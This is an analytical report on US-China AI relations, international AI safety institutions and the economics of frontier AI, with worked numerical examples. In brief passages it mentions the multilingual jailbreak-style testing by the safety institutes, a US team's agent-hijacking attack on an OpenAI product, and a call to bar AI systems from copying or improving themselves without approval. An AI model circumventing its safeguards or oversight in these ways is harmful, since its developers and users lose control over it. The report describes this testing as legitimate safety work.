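Researchers who never write a paper together still review each other's work for journals and conferences. American sanctions have twice disrupted this reviewing, because the organisations that run it must obey American law even when they serve researchers worldwide.

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American society that publishes much of the world's research on electronics and computing, then told its journal editors to stop using Huawei employees as reviewers. Its lawyers feared that sending them unpublished papers might count as exporting technology. Chinese researchers protested, and some resigned from editorial boards. Within days the Commerce Department clarified the rules, and IEEE lifted the restriction.

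A similar dispute broke out in March 2026 over NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference. The organisers wrote in that year's handbook that they could not accept papers from anyone on the US government's list of "Specially Designated Nationals" or anyone affiliated with them. They also linked to a government search tool that covers many more organisations. According to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026), the change effectively barred Huawei, a former sponsor of the conference, and SMIC, a Chinese chip maker. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reported that researchers were also unsure whether people at sanctioned institutions could still edit or review.

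The response in China was quick and coordinated. On 25 March the China Computer Federation called on researchers to stop submitting to or reviewing for NeurIPS, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*. The federation also threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues. Two other societies joined the protest the next day. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, stopped funding travel to NeurIPS and said it would no longer count papers from the 2026 conference when evaluating researchers.

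NeurIPS apologised the same day. It said the search tool went well beyond what the law required, and blamed a misunderstanding between its foundation and its lawyers. It corrected the link and said it welcomed papers from "all compliant institutions and individuals". The remaining restriction applies to a list that targets drug traffickers and terrorist groups, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

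That did not end the boycott. The Wire China reported in April that CAST still refused to count NeurIPS papers, and that the episode had strengthened the case in China for an AI research system independent of the United States. Researchers still have some room, because other Chinese academic societies can recognise the papers. The conference is due to open in Sydney on 6 December 2026, with further sites in Atlanta and Paris, according to NeurIPS (2026). It is too early to know how many Chinese researchers will stay away.

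In both disputes the organisers reversed the restriction within days, so these ties recovered much faster than those in the 1920s. But in 2026 the reversal no longer satisfied the Chinese side. Chinese institutions have more conferences of their own to offer, and they had now seen two American-based organisations go further than the law required in excluding Chinese researchers. Moving the meeting to Australia doesn't remove the risk, since the foundation that accepts the papers is still in California.

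### Whether AI research is splitting into blocs

If Chinese researchers do build a separate system, other countries will have to decide how closely to work with each side. Gallo and colleagues looked for signs of this in almost 2 million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and another 1.2 million papers that cited them.

The study compared real ties with those in random networks because raw counts of joint papers mostly reflect size. In 2021, researchers in France wrote 198 AI papers with colleagues in Italy and only 52 with colleagues in Tunisia. But papers with France made up about 15 percent of Tunisia's joint work and only 5 percent of Italy's, so France's tie with Tunisia is much closer in relative terms.

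Between 2017 and 2021, the United States had closer research ties than expected by chance with 46 countries across South America, Europe, Africa and Asia. China had such ties with only 17, mostly neighbours or long-standing partners such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The tie between the United States and China weakened in relative terms, as did the rate at which their researchers cited each other. The weakening began in the 2000s, well before the China Initiative, so politics after 2018 can't have started it.

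Gallo and colleagues then sorted the 30 countries that publish the most AI research by how their ties had changed. Britain and Germany moved towards the United States and away from China, while India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan did the opposite. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both. Others, including Brazil and Russia, moved towards China without clearly moving away from the United States.

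These groups are less certain than they sound. Australia and Spain appear to have moved towards both the United States and China in one analysis but only towards China in another. The groups also describe how collaboration changed, not how much of it there was. India moved away from the United States but still worked with it more than chance would predict. Two other kinds of random network gave similar overall results, but the data on joint papers stop in 2021.

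Research ties also don't always match political alliances. As of 2021, India, Singapore and South Korea were moving towards China in AI research, yet all three later joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains. Their governments may eventually press scientists to align with the US too, or scientists may keep choosing partners for their own reasons.

Ties between American and Chinese AI researchers had weakened but not broken by 2021, when they still published more joint papers than in 2000. The rest of the world has partly regrouped around the two countries, but six countries moved closer to both and could keep passing results between them. Neutral countries were in a similar position after 1914, and Iaria and colleagues found that scientists there kept citing foreign research much as before. Even so, the output of American biochemists fell by a third relative to that of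 biologists. Links through third countries may keep a research network connected without giving scientists on either side the access they had before.

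## What has kept international cooperation on AI safety going, and what has broken it

Governments began to cooperate on the dangers of AI when research ties between the United States and China were already weakening. In November 2023 both countries, 26 others and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park acknowledging that the most capable AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. Britain, the host, commissioned an international report on the science and announced an AI safety institute. The United States announced a similar institute the same week.

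Most of what came out of that meeting still exists three years later, though several bodies have changed their names or aims and the American government has stopped supporting some of the work. Comparing how they have fared gives some idea of what this kind of cooperation needs.

### Borrowed staff

A large secretariat was the best protection against closure among the older organisations that Debre and Dijkstra studied. International AI safety bodies have mostly borrowed their staff from elsewhere.

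The neural network researcher Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report. About 100 experts write it, and a small team at the British institute organises the work. Some 30 governments, along with the EU, the OECD and the United Nations, nominated advisers for the first edition. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by the first full report in January 2025, two short updates that autumn and a second full report in February 2026. The report summarises research and doesn't recommend policies, so a government can back it without committing itself to anything.

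The United States supported the first full International AI Safety Report but declined to back the second, which China, Britain and the EU backed. The second edition still came out in time for the New Delhi summit, and researchers at American universities helped to write it. A literature review needs editors, meetings and experts' time, none of which the American government controls. The report would be at greater risk if Britain withdrew its support, although the staff are few enough that another government could afford to replace them.

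The UN panel has a broader base. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, together with a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and restricted both to non-military uses of AI. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in 2027. UN staff support the panel, so it doesn't depend on one host country. But the UN is short of money. It cut its budget for 2026, and the United States, which is supposed to pay 22 percent of the regular budget, has fallen far behind on its payments.

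Bengio has also co-chaired the UN panel, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The world's two main assessments of AI therefore rely partly on the same person, and they cover much of the same research. Governments may eventually ask why they need both.

A similar overlap ended the independence of an older body, the Global Partnership on AI. Canada and France proposed it in 2018, and the first Trump administration initially objected but joined as a founding member in 2020. Its experts studied subjects such as data governance and the future of work. The OECD housed the partnership's secretariat in Paris and also ran its own AI programme, with many of the same member countries. In July 2024 the members merged the two under the partnership's name, with 44 countries taking part.

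Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's method would count the merger as the partnership's death at the age of four, whereas von Borzyskowski and Vabulas would probably say that its work continued. The merger gave the partnership's experts a permanent organisation to work in, the OECD, which was not among the 66 bodies that Trump ordered agencies to leave in January 2026. A merger between the AI Safety Report and the UN panel would not necessarily be a failure either.

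China took the more traditional route of founding a new organisation. Roytburg reports that it launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and presented it to developing countries as a way to share AI. A wealthy sponsor can give such a body the staff that the others lack, but the body then depends on one government, as the AI Safety Report does.

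### The same test in different countries

Technical organisations have historically lasted longer than security ones, and the network of AI safety institutes started with the technical job of finding out whether separate teams that test the same AI model get the same answer. The network launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not a member.

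Small choices in how a model is tested can change its score a lot. Suppose teams in two countries each ask 200 different questions of a model that answers 60 percent of questions correctly. Chance alone can put their scores 10 points apart. If one team also lets the model try each question three times and counts any correct answer, its score could rise to 94 percent, assuming the tries are independent. A government that compared the two scores might conclude that the model had improved, or that the other country was hiding something.

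In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They examined its academic knowledge, its abilities in several languages, and whether it invented facts when asked to answer from a given text. Anyone could download the model, so none of the institutes needed special access.

Singapore led the second exercise in February 2025. The institutes tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts designed to make the models reveal private information, help with crimes, infringe copyright or ignore their safety rules. The models' safeguards held up better in some languages than in others. The institutes also compared human judgments of the answers with those of another AI model, and found that the AI judge was more reliable in some cases than in others.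 That would have been hard to discover in one country, since few institutes employ people who can assess answers in both Telugu and Kiswahili.

In July 2025 the institutes published their third exercise, which tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer instead of just answering questions. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cyberattacks. Such tests were so new that the institutes concentrated on how to run them properly and drew few conclusions about the models.

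The published accounts of the second and third exercises credit the network's other nine founding members but not the United States. The work continued without the leading country because most of it needed only translators, test questions and computers to run existing models. Institutes that want to examine an unreleased American model need its developer's permission. The network has therefore shown that it can develop methods without the United States, but not that it could apply them to the most capable systems if the US government objected.

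Some of its early funding disappeared. At the launch, the US government promised $3.8 million through its foreign aid agency, USAID, for work on safe AI in partner countries, but the Trump administration closed USAID in 2025.

### Dropping the word "safety"

Three of these bodies have changed their names. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The institute had already worked mainly on severe risks, so its researchers could continue much as before.

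The American institute, which had helped found an international network, changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted it to evaluate both American and foreign systems, and to protect American companies from what he considered burdensome regulation abroad. It went on to publish unfavourable assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's. A year later, officials told it to stop publishing.

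The network met in San Diego in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain taking over as coordinator. The new name describes the joint tests fairly well, and hardly any government objects to measurement.

Removing a word from a body's name is an easy way to keep it going when political attitudes change, but its members may also stop doing the work the word described. In Britain and in the network, the testing continued under the new names. In the United States it continued privately, which is of limited use to other countries.

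A security institute can more easily justify its budget at home, but the "security" label may also give intelligence agencies more reason to restrict what it shares. The network would have little left to do if its members treated test results as secret.

### After an election

International agreements on AI safety have lasted longer than several of the governments that made them. The Paris summit of February 2025 was the first after Trump returned to office. About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, signed a statement in favour of inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that nobody would win the future of AI through "hand-wringing about safety". The British government complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and had too little on national security.

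The two countries refused for nearly opposite reasons, so their refusals are poor evidence of a joint retreat from safety. The refusals also did not end their practical work together. Before the election, their institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In September 2025, seven months after the summit, OpenAI reported that both institutes were still looking for weaknesses in its products. The American team had found an attack that took over one of OpenAI's agents about half the time, and the company fixed the flaw within one business day.

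The United States signed again at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries in all, including Britain and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration that was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. At the same summit, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. India seems to have got both the United States and China to sign partly by asking very little of them.

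The summits have no permanent secretariat, and each host chooses the theme. The first was called the AI Safety Summit, and the one in New Delhi was called the AI Impact Summit. This flexibility keeps leaders coming, but nobody is responsible for checking whether earlier promises were kept. At Seoul in May 2024, for example, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, but each could decide for itself which risks were intolerable and whether it had kept its promise.

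Emmanuel Macron tried again on 9 November 2026 with a remote meeting of governments and companies. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a joint text, according to Libnanews (2026). They agreed to disclose known risks and to build in ways to interrupt their models. Independent assessments are to cover malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory will hold the results that aren't sensitive. The text goes further than the Seoul promises by calling for outside assessment, but the French presidency gave no timetable and, as with Seoul, no penalties for companies that do nothing.

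Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and Britain's, Andy Burnham, both offered their countries' AI institutes as sources of expertise. Takaichi also stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring. Summit leaders now have technical staff they can assign work to, which they did not have before the Bletchley summit.

Agreements between two countries may survive changes of government more easily. Britain and Canada announced a partnership on the science of AI safety in May 2024, when Rishi Sunak and Justin Trudeau were prime ministers. The governments of Burnham and Mark Carney renewed it in October 2026. By then Britain had changed governing party and then changed prime minister again, while Canada had changed prime minister within the same party.

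The text of the partnership, published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer (2026), commits Britain and Canada to work on compatible security standards and to hold regular exchanges on what frontier AI can do. They will only "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which would involve more work. They plan to share sensitive information through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes Australia, New Zealand and its strongest member, the United States.

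Both governments had reasons to continue, since Canada has strong researchers and Britain has a well-funded testing institute. They didn't have to persuade 80 other countries, and neither country had elected a government that opposed the original idea. The renewal is good evidence that cooperation between friendly countries can survive ordinary changes of government. It doesn't show whether cooperation would survive if one of them elected a government as hostile to international AI governance as Trump's.

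### Research that rivals can share

Another problem for American and Chinese officials is that discoveries that make AI safer may also make it more powerful. For instance, a hospital and an army can both use a method that makes models follow instructions more reliably.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) examines how such cooperation could go wrong. Cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival an opportunity to do damage, perhaps by hiding a flaw in shared software. How serious these risks are depends on the subject, so the paper assesses different areas of safety work separately.

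They consider verification and shared protocols suitable, but are more cautious about joint evaluations and shared infrastructure. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as a promise not to train models above a certain size. Shared protocols include procedures for handling an incident. Joint evaluations are riskier because a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, for example, has to contain some of the dangerous knowledge it tests for. The questions could also show the other side which weapons a government worries about most.

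Research on verification could also help with the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, even if it began before governments were ready to make any promises. But cooperating on the research doesn't oblige a state to accept inspectors afterwards, and a state might join mainly to learn how inspections work and how to evade them.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's plans for talks with China keep largely to safer topics. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is safer because an official can describe how to organise a test without handing over the questions or the model. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution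 similarly thinks cooperation could begin with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hold it back.

Scientists from both countries have meanwhile been meeting unofficially at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023 and continued in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell have taken part, as have Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from Tsinghua University. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed, among other things, that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or help build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice they called for more research on how states could verify each other's claims about AI safety.

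These meetings resemble the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons from 1957. The scientists can keep talking when their governments don't, as they did in 2025, when official talks on AI had lapsed. They need only visas, travel money and a willingness to be seen together. But their agreements bind nobody, and the meetings rely heavily on a few eminent people, so like other hub networks they are vulnerable to losing them. It is also hard to tell how much the meetings influence officials.

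### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Official talks between the US and China on AI have stopped and started again. The two sides first met in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden, and did not hold a second round before Trump took office. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments should talk about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York that September. This was the first dialogue on AI under Trump, as Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had pointed out beforehand, though China's commerce ministry called it the first between the two countries.

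The dialogue resumed after 28 months, a better recovery than many scientific ties made after the First World War. But officials had to arrange the new talks from scratch rather than resume an existing routine, and the talks could lapse again if the two presidents lost interest.

At their Washington summit later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to hold another round of talks by November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to the account reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the White House also announced that both sides would use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry still called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two militaries were to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications. It also quotes the Beijing analyst Wang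 Zichen, who saw the working-level contacts as an attempt to make the relationship "more durable and institutionalized".

In public, the two presidents described the purpose differently. Trump told the UN General Assembly that week that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". He added that China agreed. Xi, standing beside him at the White House, said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. That summer he had called for more laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, as Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* notes.

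Neither Trump's nor Xi's words are a reliable guide to what his government will do. Trump's Treasury secretary proposed the notification mechanism. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and the same week told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate rules for safety. Xi's appeals for cooperation also serve China's interest in getting Washington to loosen its controls on chips. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. The Chinese government could believe that AI is dangerous and still use those dangers to argue against the controls.

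### A warning line without a threshold

By mid-November the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes. Officials still had details to settle when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, eight weeks after agreeing to create the channel. The delay alone is not a bad sign, since the United States and the Soviet Union took about ten weeks to open their hotline after signing the agreement for it in June 1963.

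The missing threshold matters more. Suppose AI agents from one country break into important computer systems in the other 100 times, 90 times by accident and 10 times in a deliberate attack. If the first country warns the other about 72 of the accidents (80 percent) and sends false warnings for 3 of the attacks, then 72 of its 75 warnings are true. The chance that a break-in is an attack falls from 10 percent to 4 percent after a warning, but rises to 28 percent if no warning comes, because 7 of the 25 unreported cases are attacks.

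Now suppose that officials can't agree on which accidents are serious and report only 20 percent of them. They send 18 honest warnings and 3 false ones. The chance of an attack after a warning is then about 14 percent, slightly higher than if there were no channel, so nobody would have much reason to trust the channel. Christopher LaRoche argues in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article, cited by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

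The Cold War also offers a precedent for countries reporting AI incidents to each other. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Officials knew roughly what to report. AI incidents are harder to define because they range from a chatbot's bad advice to many AI agents attacking a company. The country responsible may also not notice an incident for days.

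The AI channel could also remain formally open for decades and still fail when needed, because one side can refuse to answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. Beijing declined the call, even though the two militaries had had a telephone link for about 15 years. China has treated such contacts as something it can suspend to show displeasure, whereas American officials tend to want them most during a crisis.

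In September, Dario Amodei proposed to the Security Council that governments begin with small agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then find ways to verify them, and only then build a global alert system. The United States and China have begun with the alerts instead. This is easier because neither has to admit inspectors or give anything up, but each will have to take the other's explanations on trust.

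### An understanding that nobody wrote down

The Shenzhen meeting produced another promise that is difficult to check. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. VOA reports that the two governments did not include this in any written statement after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government had explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it.

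The Shenzhen understanding is in some ways weaker than what Xi agreed with Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024. The two leaders affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more weapons, but only one side has described it publicly. A later American official could describe it differently, and China could deny having agreed to those words.

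Even an honest government might not know whether it was complying. A human takes part in a decision whether an officer spends an hour reviewing a target or has five seconds to approve a list a machine drew up. An outside observer might see the same missile launch in either case. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions humans must make. Bessent's phrase "major military operation", quoted in The Straits Times, also leaves open what counts as major.

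Even an oral understanding gives officials on both sides a reason to write matching rules for their own forces, and it could lead to a written agreement. But disputes over chips could undermine it. The latest US restrictions cover chips that Chinese companies use through data centres abroad. Guo Shan, a Beijing-watcher at Hutong Research, told CNA that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably reduced the chance of talks on AI safety. She said Chinese officials could see the American cabinet quarrelling and didn't know whom to talk to. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 in Miami in December.

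### What three years can show

AI safety cooperation has worked best on narrow tasks that participants could do with what they already had. The joint tests and the AI Safety Report continued without full American support. There have been enough staff and money so far, mostly because the work is cheap and a few hosts, above all Britain, have been willing to pay. The main bodies have survived changes of government, though the American institute now contributes much less in public.

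Researchers have identified subjects that rivals could study together with limited risk, but officials in Washington and Beijing have only begun to discuss them. The last condition, a way to check promises, has not been met. Companies can sign the Paris call and ignore it, and neither country can tell whether the other keeps a human in charge of its weapons.

None of this can establish that the bodies are durable, because fragile organisations also usually survive their first few years. In the earlier example, fragile organisations had a 5 percent chance of closing each year and sturdy ones had a 1 percent chance. After three years, 86 percent of the fragile ones and 97 percent of the sturdy ones would still exist. If a new body was equally likely to be either kind, surviving three years would raise the chance that it is sturdy from 50 percent to 53 percent. Surviving 20 years would raise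 it to 70 percent.

A shock can be better evidence of whether a body is sturdy than several quiet years. If sturdy bodies survive the loss of their most powerful supporter 90 percent of the time and fragile ones 50 percent, then surviving would raise the chance that a body is sturdy from 50 percent to 64 percent. The AI Safety Report has survived something like that once. The incident channel hasn't yet faced a serious incident, and the network hasn't had to test a dangerous new model that the owner's government wanted to withhold.

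## Whether the cost and speed of frontier AI change the comparison

The oldest international AI safety bodies are about three years old, and the four completed periods of national scientific leadership that Yuasa identified all ended before anyone had built an electronic computer. Both records may be poor guides to frontier AI, which costs far more than earlier science, changes faster, and has begun to speed up AI research.

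### A lead that belongs to companies

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a group that tracks AI progress, reports that such spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Much of the money pays for computers that the companies rent out or use for other services, so it isn't a research budget, but the 2026 total is hundreds of times what CERN spends in a year.

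Paying for one large training run would not be enough to catch up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and experiments took the rest. Companies now publish too little about their methods for a newcomer to skip those experiments.

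The US government has real power over these companies. It decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China, and the Defense Production Act lets a president put government orders ahead of commercial ones. But it doesn't set the companies' research plans or pay for most of their work, and their interests can differ from its own. Nvidia, for instance, lobbied for years to sell China better chips than the government wanted to allow. A government that took over an AI company could keep the data centres but lose the researchers, and Waldinger's results suggest that losing the researchers would be worse than losing the data centres.

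A company's lead doesn't always clearly belong to one country. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind, headquartered in London, under both the United States and the United Kingdom.

Secrecy may matter more for durability than ownership does. French chemists and German physicists published most of what they found, so foreigners could keep using it after France and Germany declined. If American AI companies fell behind or stopped serving foreign customers, other countries would have much less to build on.

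### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score, for about a year. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, as of July 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times since GPT-4 lost it in February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

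According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

The American companies are so close together that they can overtake each other this often without affecting the national lead. Suppose three of them each release a model every six months, two months apart, and each new model is slightly better than the last. The top place changes every two months. A Chinese company that is seven months behind never holds it, because by the time it matches one American model, they have released three more.

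At the end of 2025, for example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 points, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150. The best models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek scored about 145. The margins of error for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 overlap, so some of the 17 changes at the top may be noise. The margin of error for DeepSeek's model is entirely below both.

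Several strong companies protect a national lead in the way Ben-David thought competing universities did. But American companies share chip suppliers, power grids and visa rules, so one shock could hurt them all. The record is also too short to show that the American lead will last for decades.

### How far behind the others are

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models in 2026 vary widely. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results implied about two months. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and two of them used questions that developers could not easily have trained on. That makes its estimate more convincing, although CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments.

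Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found a difference of only 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global (2026). But differences in test scores shrink as models approach perfect scores. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent on one set of mathematics problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent. On an unpublished programming test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

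Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a gap of four to seven months in AISI's hacking tests, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI thinks the gap has instead widened slightly since October 2025. Both may be right, because AISI tested only hacking and based its latest figure on two models.

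AISI also warned that open models might not match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed American models made in April 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July, was still significantly below the newest frontier models.

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have copied it. If the United States cut off foreign access to its AI, laboratories anywhere could keep running GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that matched four-month-old American models on AISI's shorter hacking tasks. This kind of international sharing needs no treaty and can continue when governments stop cooperating. But both open models in AISI's comparison came from China, so other countries would depend on Chinese companies to keep publishing new ones.

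### When a four-month lead stays four months

If AI takes over more of the work of improving AI, a small lead could become a large one, unless the follower can speed up too.

Suppose the leader gains 14 ECI points a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured at the frontier since September 2024. A follower four months behind on the same path trails by 4.7 points. Then suppose automation doubles the leader's rate to 28 points a year. If the follower also doubles its rate when it reaches the same level, the gap grows to 9.3 points, but the follower is still four months behind.

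If the follower's rate stays at 14 points a year, it will be 18.7 points behind a year after the leader speeds up. It will then be where the leader was eight months earlier, and will need 16 months at its own pace to reach the level the leader has at that point.

Cunningham and colleagues describe such feedback with a model of algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which rises as developers need less computing power to reach a given capability. In a simplified version,

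dA/dt = cA^E

where *c* stands for inputs such as staff and chips. *E* is the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when efficiency rises by 1 percent. If *E* is below 1, growth slows down over time. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is above 1, growth keeps accelerating even when the inputs stay the same, which the economists call self-sustaining acceleration.

Two countries with the same *c* and *E* that start four months apart stay four months apart in all three cases, but the difference in their efficiency can grow much larger. If *E* is 1.32 and the first doubling takes 12 months, each later doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before. The leader is at first about a quarter more efficient than the follower. After 44 months, it has doubled its efficiency six times and is twice as efficient as the follower.

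If the follower's *c* is 20% smaller, each of its doublings takes 25% longer, so it completes its sixth doubling 15 months after the leader rather than four months after. A shortage of inputs would also widen the lead, even if progress did not accelerate.

### Whether AI research is accelerating itself

To find out whether AI has reached self-sustaining acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers. The result has to be above 1.

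The first number is the return to research, set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both grown about threefold a year. The second is how much a more capable AI adds to research effort, which nobody has measured well. The third is how much improvements in algorithms raise capability, estimated at 6.5 on a scale based on the ECI. The second number therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by more than about 15 percent.

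The economists roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9 percent. Studies in early 2025 had found no clear benefit from AI, but in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude's score rose by 16 points over roughly that period, and 9 percent per point, compounded 16 times, gives a factor of four. At 15 percent per point, the staff would have become about nine times as productive.

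Both the estimate and the threshold are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a survey by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, technical workers reported that AI made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive. A factor of two would mean an increase of about 4 percent per point. But the economists also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. If research inputs still grew threefold, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate.

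AI's contribution also seems to be growing. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. That growth shows how much OpenAI values the help, but it is also a large new input, and acceleration is self-sustaining only if research gets faster without extra inputs.

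On the other hand, AI may soon use up the easy improvements, leaving harder ones that need more experiments or better data. Growth in computing power may also slow. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. AI could also improve much more at tasks with easily checked answers, such as making code run faster, than at choosing research questions.

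In an August 2025 forecast, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines hardware and algorithms, would triple by 2029. People with strong forecasting records gave 8 percent. Evidence since then makes acceleration look more likely, but the central estimate is that it is not yet self-sustaining.

### How much time chip controls buy

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In November 2026 the best chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence was the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, according to Bessent in The Straits Times. He said that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind.

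Chinese models are only months behind, and a rough calculation may help explain the difference. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, by estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected. Together, they multiply effective computing power by about 13.5 a year. If the leader has *r* times as much computing power as a follower with equally good methods, the follower's delay in months is

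12 × ln r / ln 13.5

According to the UN panel's figures, the United States has five times as much supercomputing power for AI as China. With *r* at 5, the delay is about seven months, the same as Epoch AI's average. The match is partly luck, because no company trains a model on a whole country's chips, and Chinese developers can learn from American models. But the formula suggests that even much stricter controls might add little to the delay. Doubling the American advantage to tenfold would add only about three months.

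If computing power stopped growing and only algorithms improved, the same fivefold advantage would amount to a lead of about 18 months. Some research discussed by Cunningham and colleagues also suggests that new methods work well only with a lot of computing power. If so, controls could have a larger effect, because a country without enough chips could learn the leader's methods and still gain little from them.

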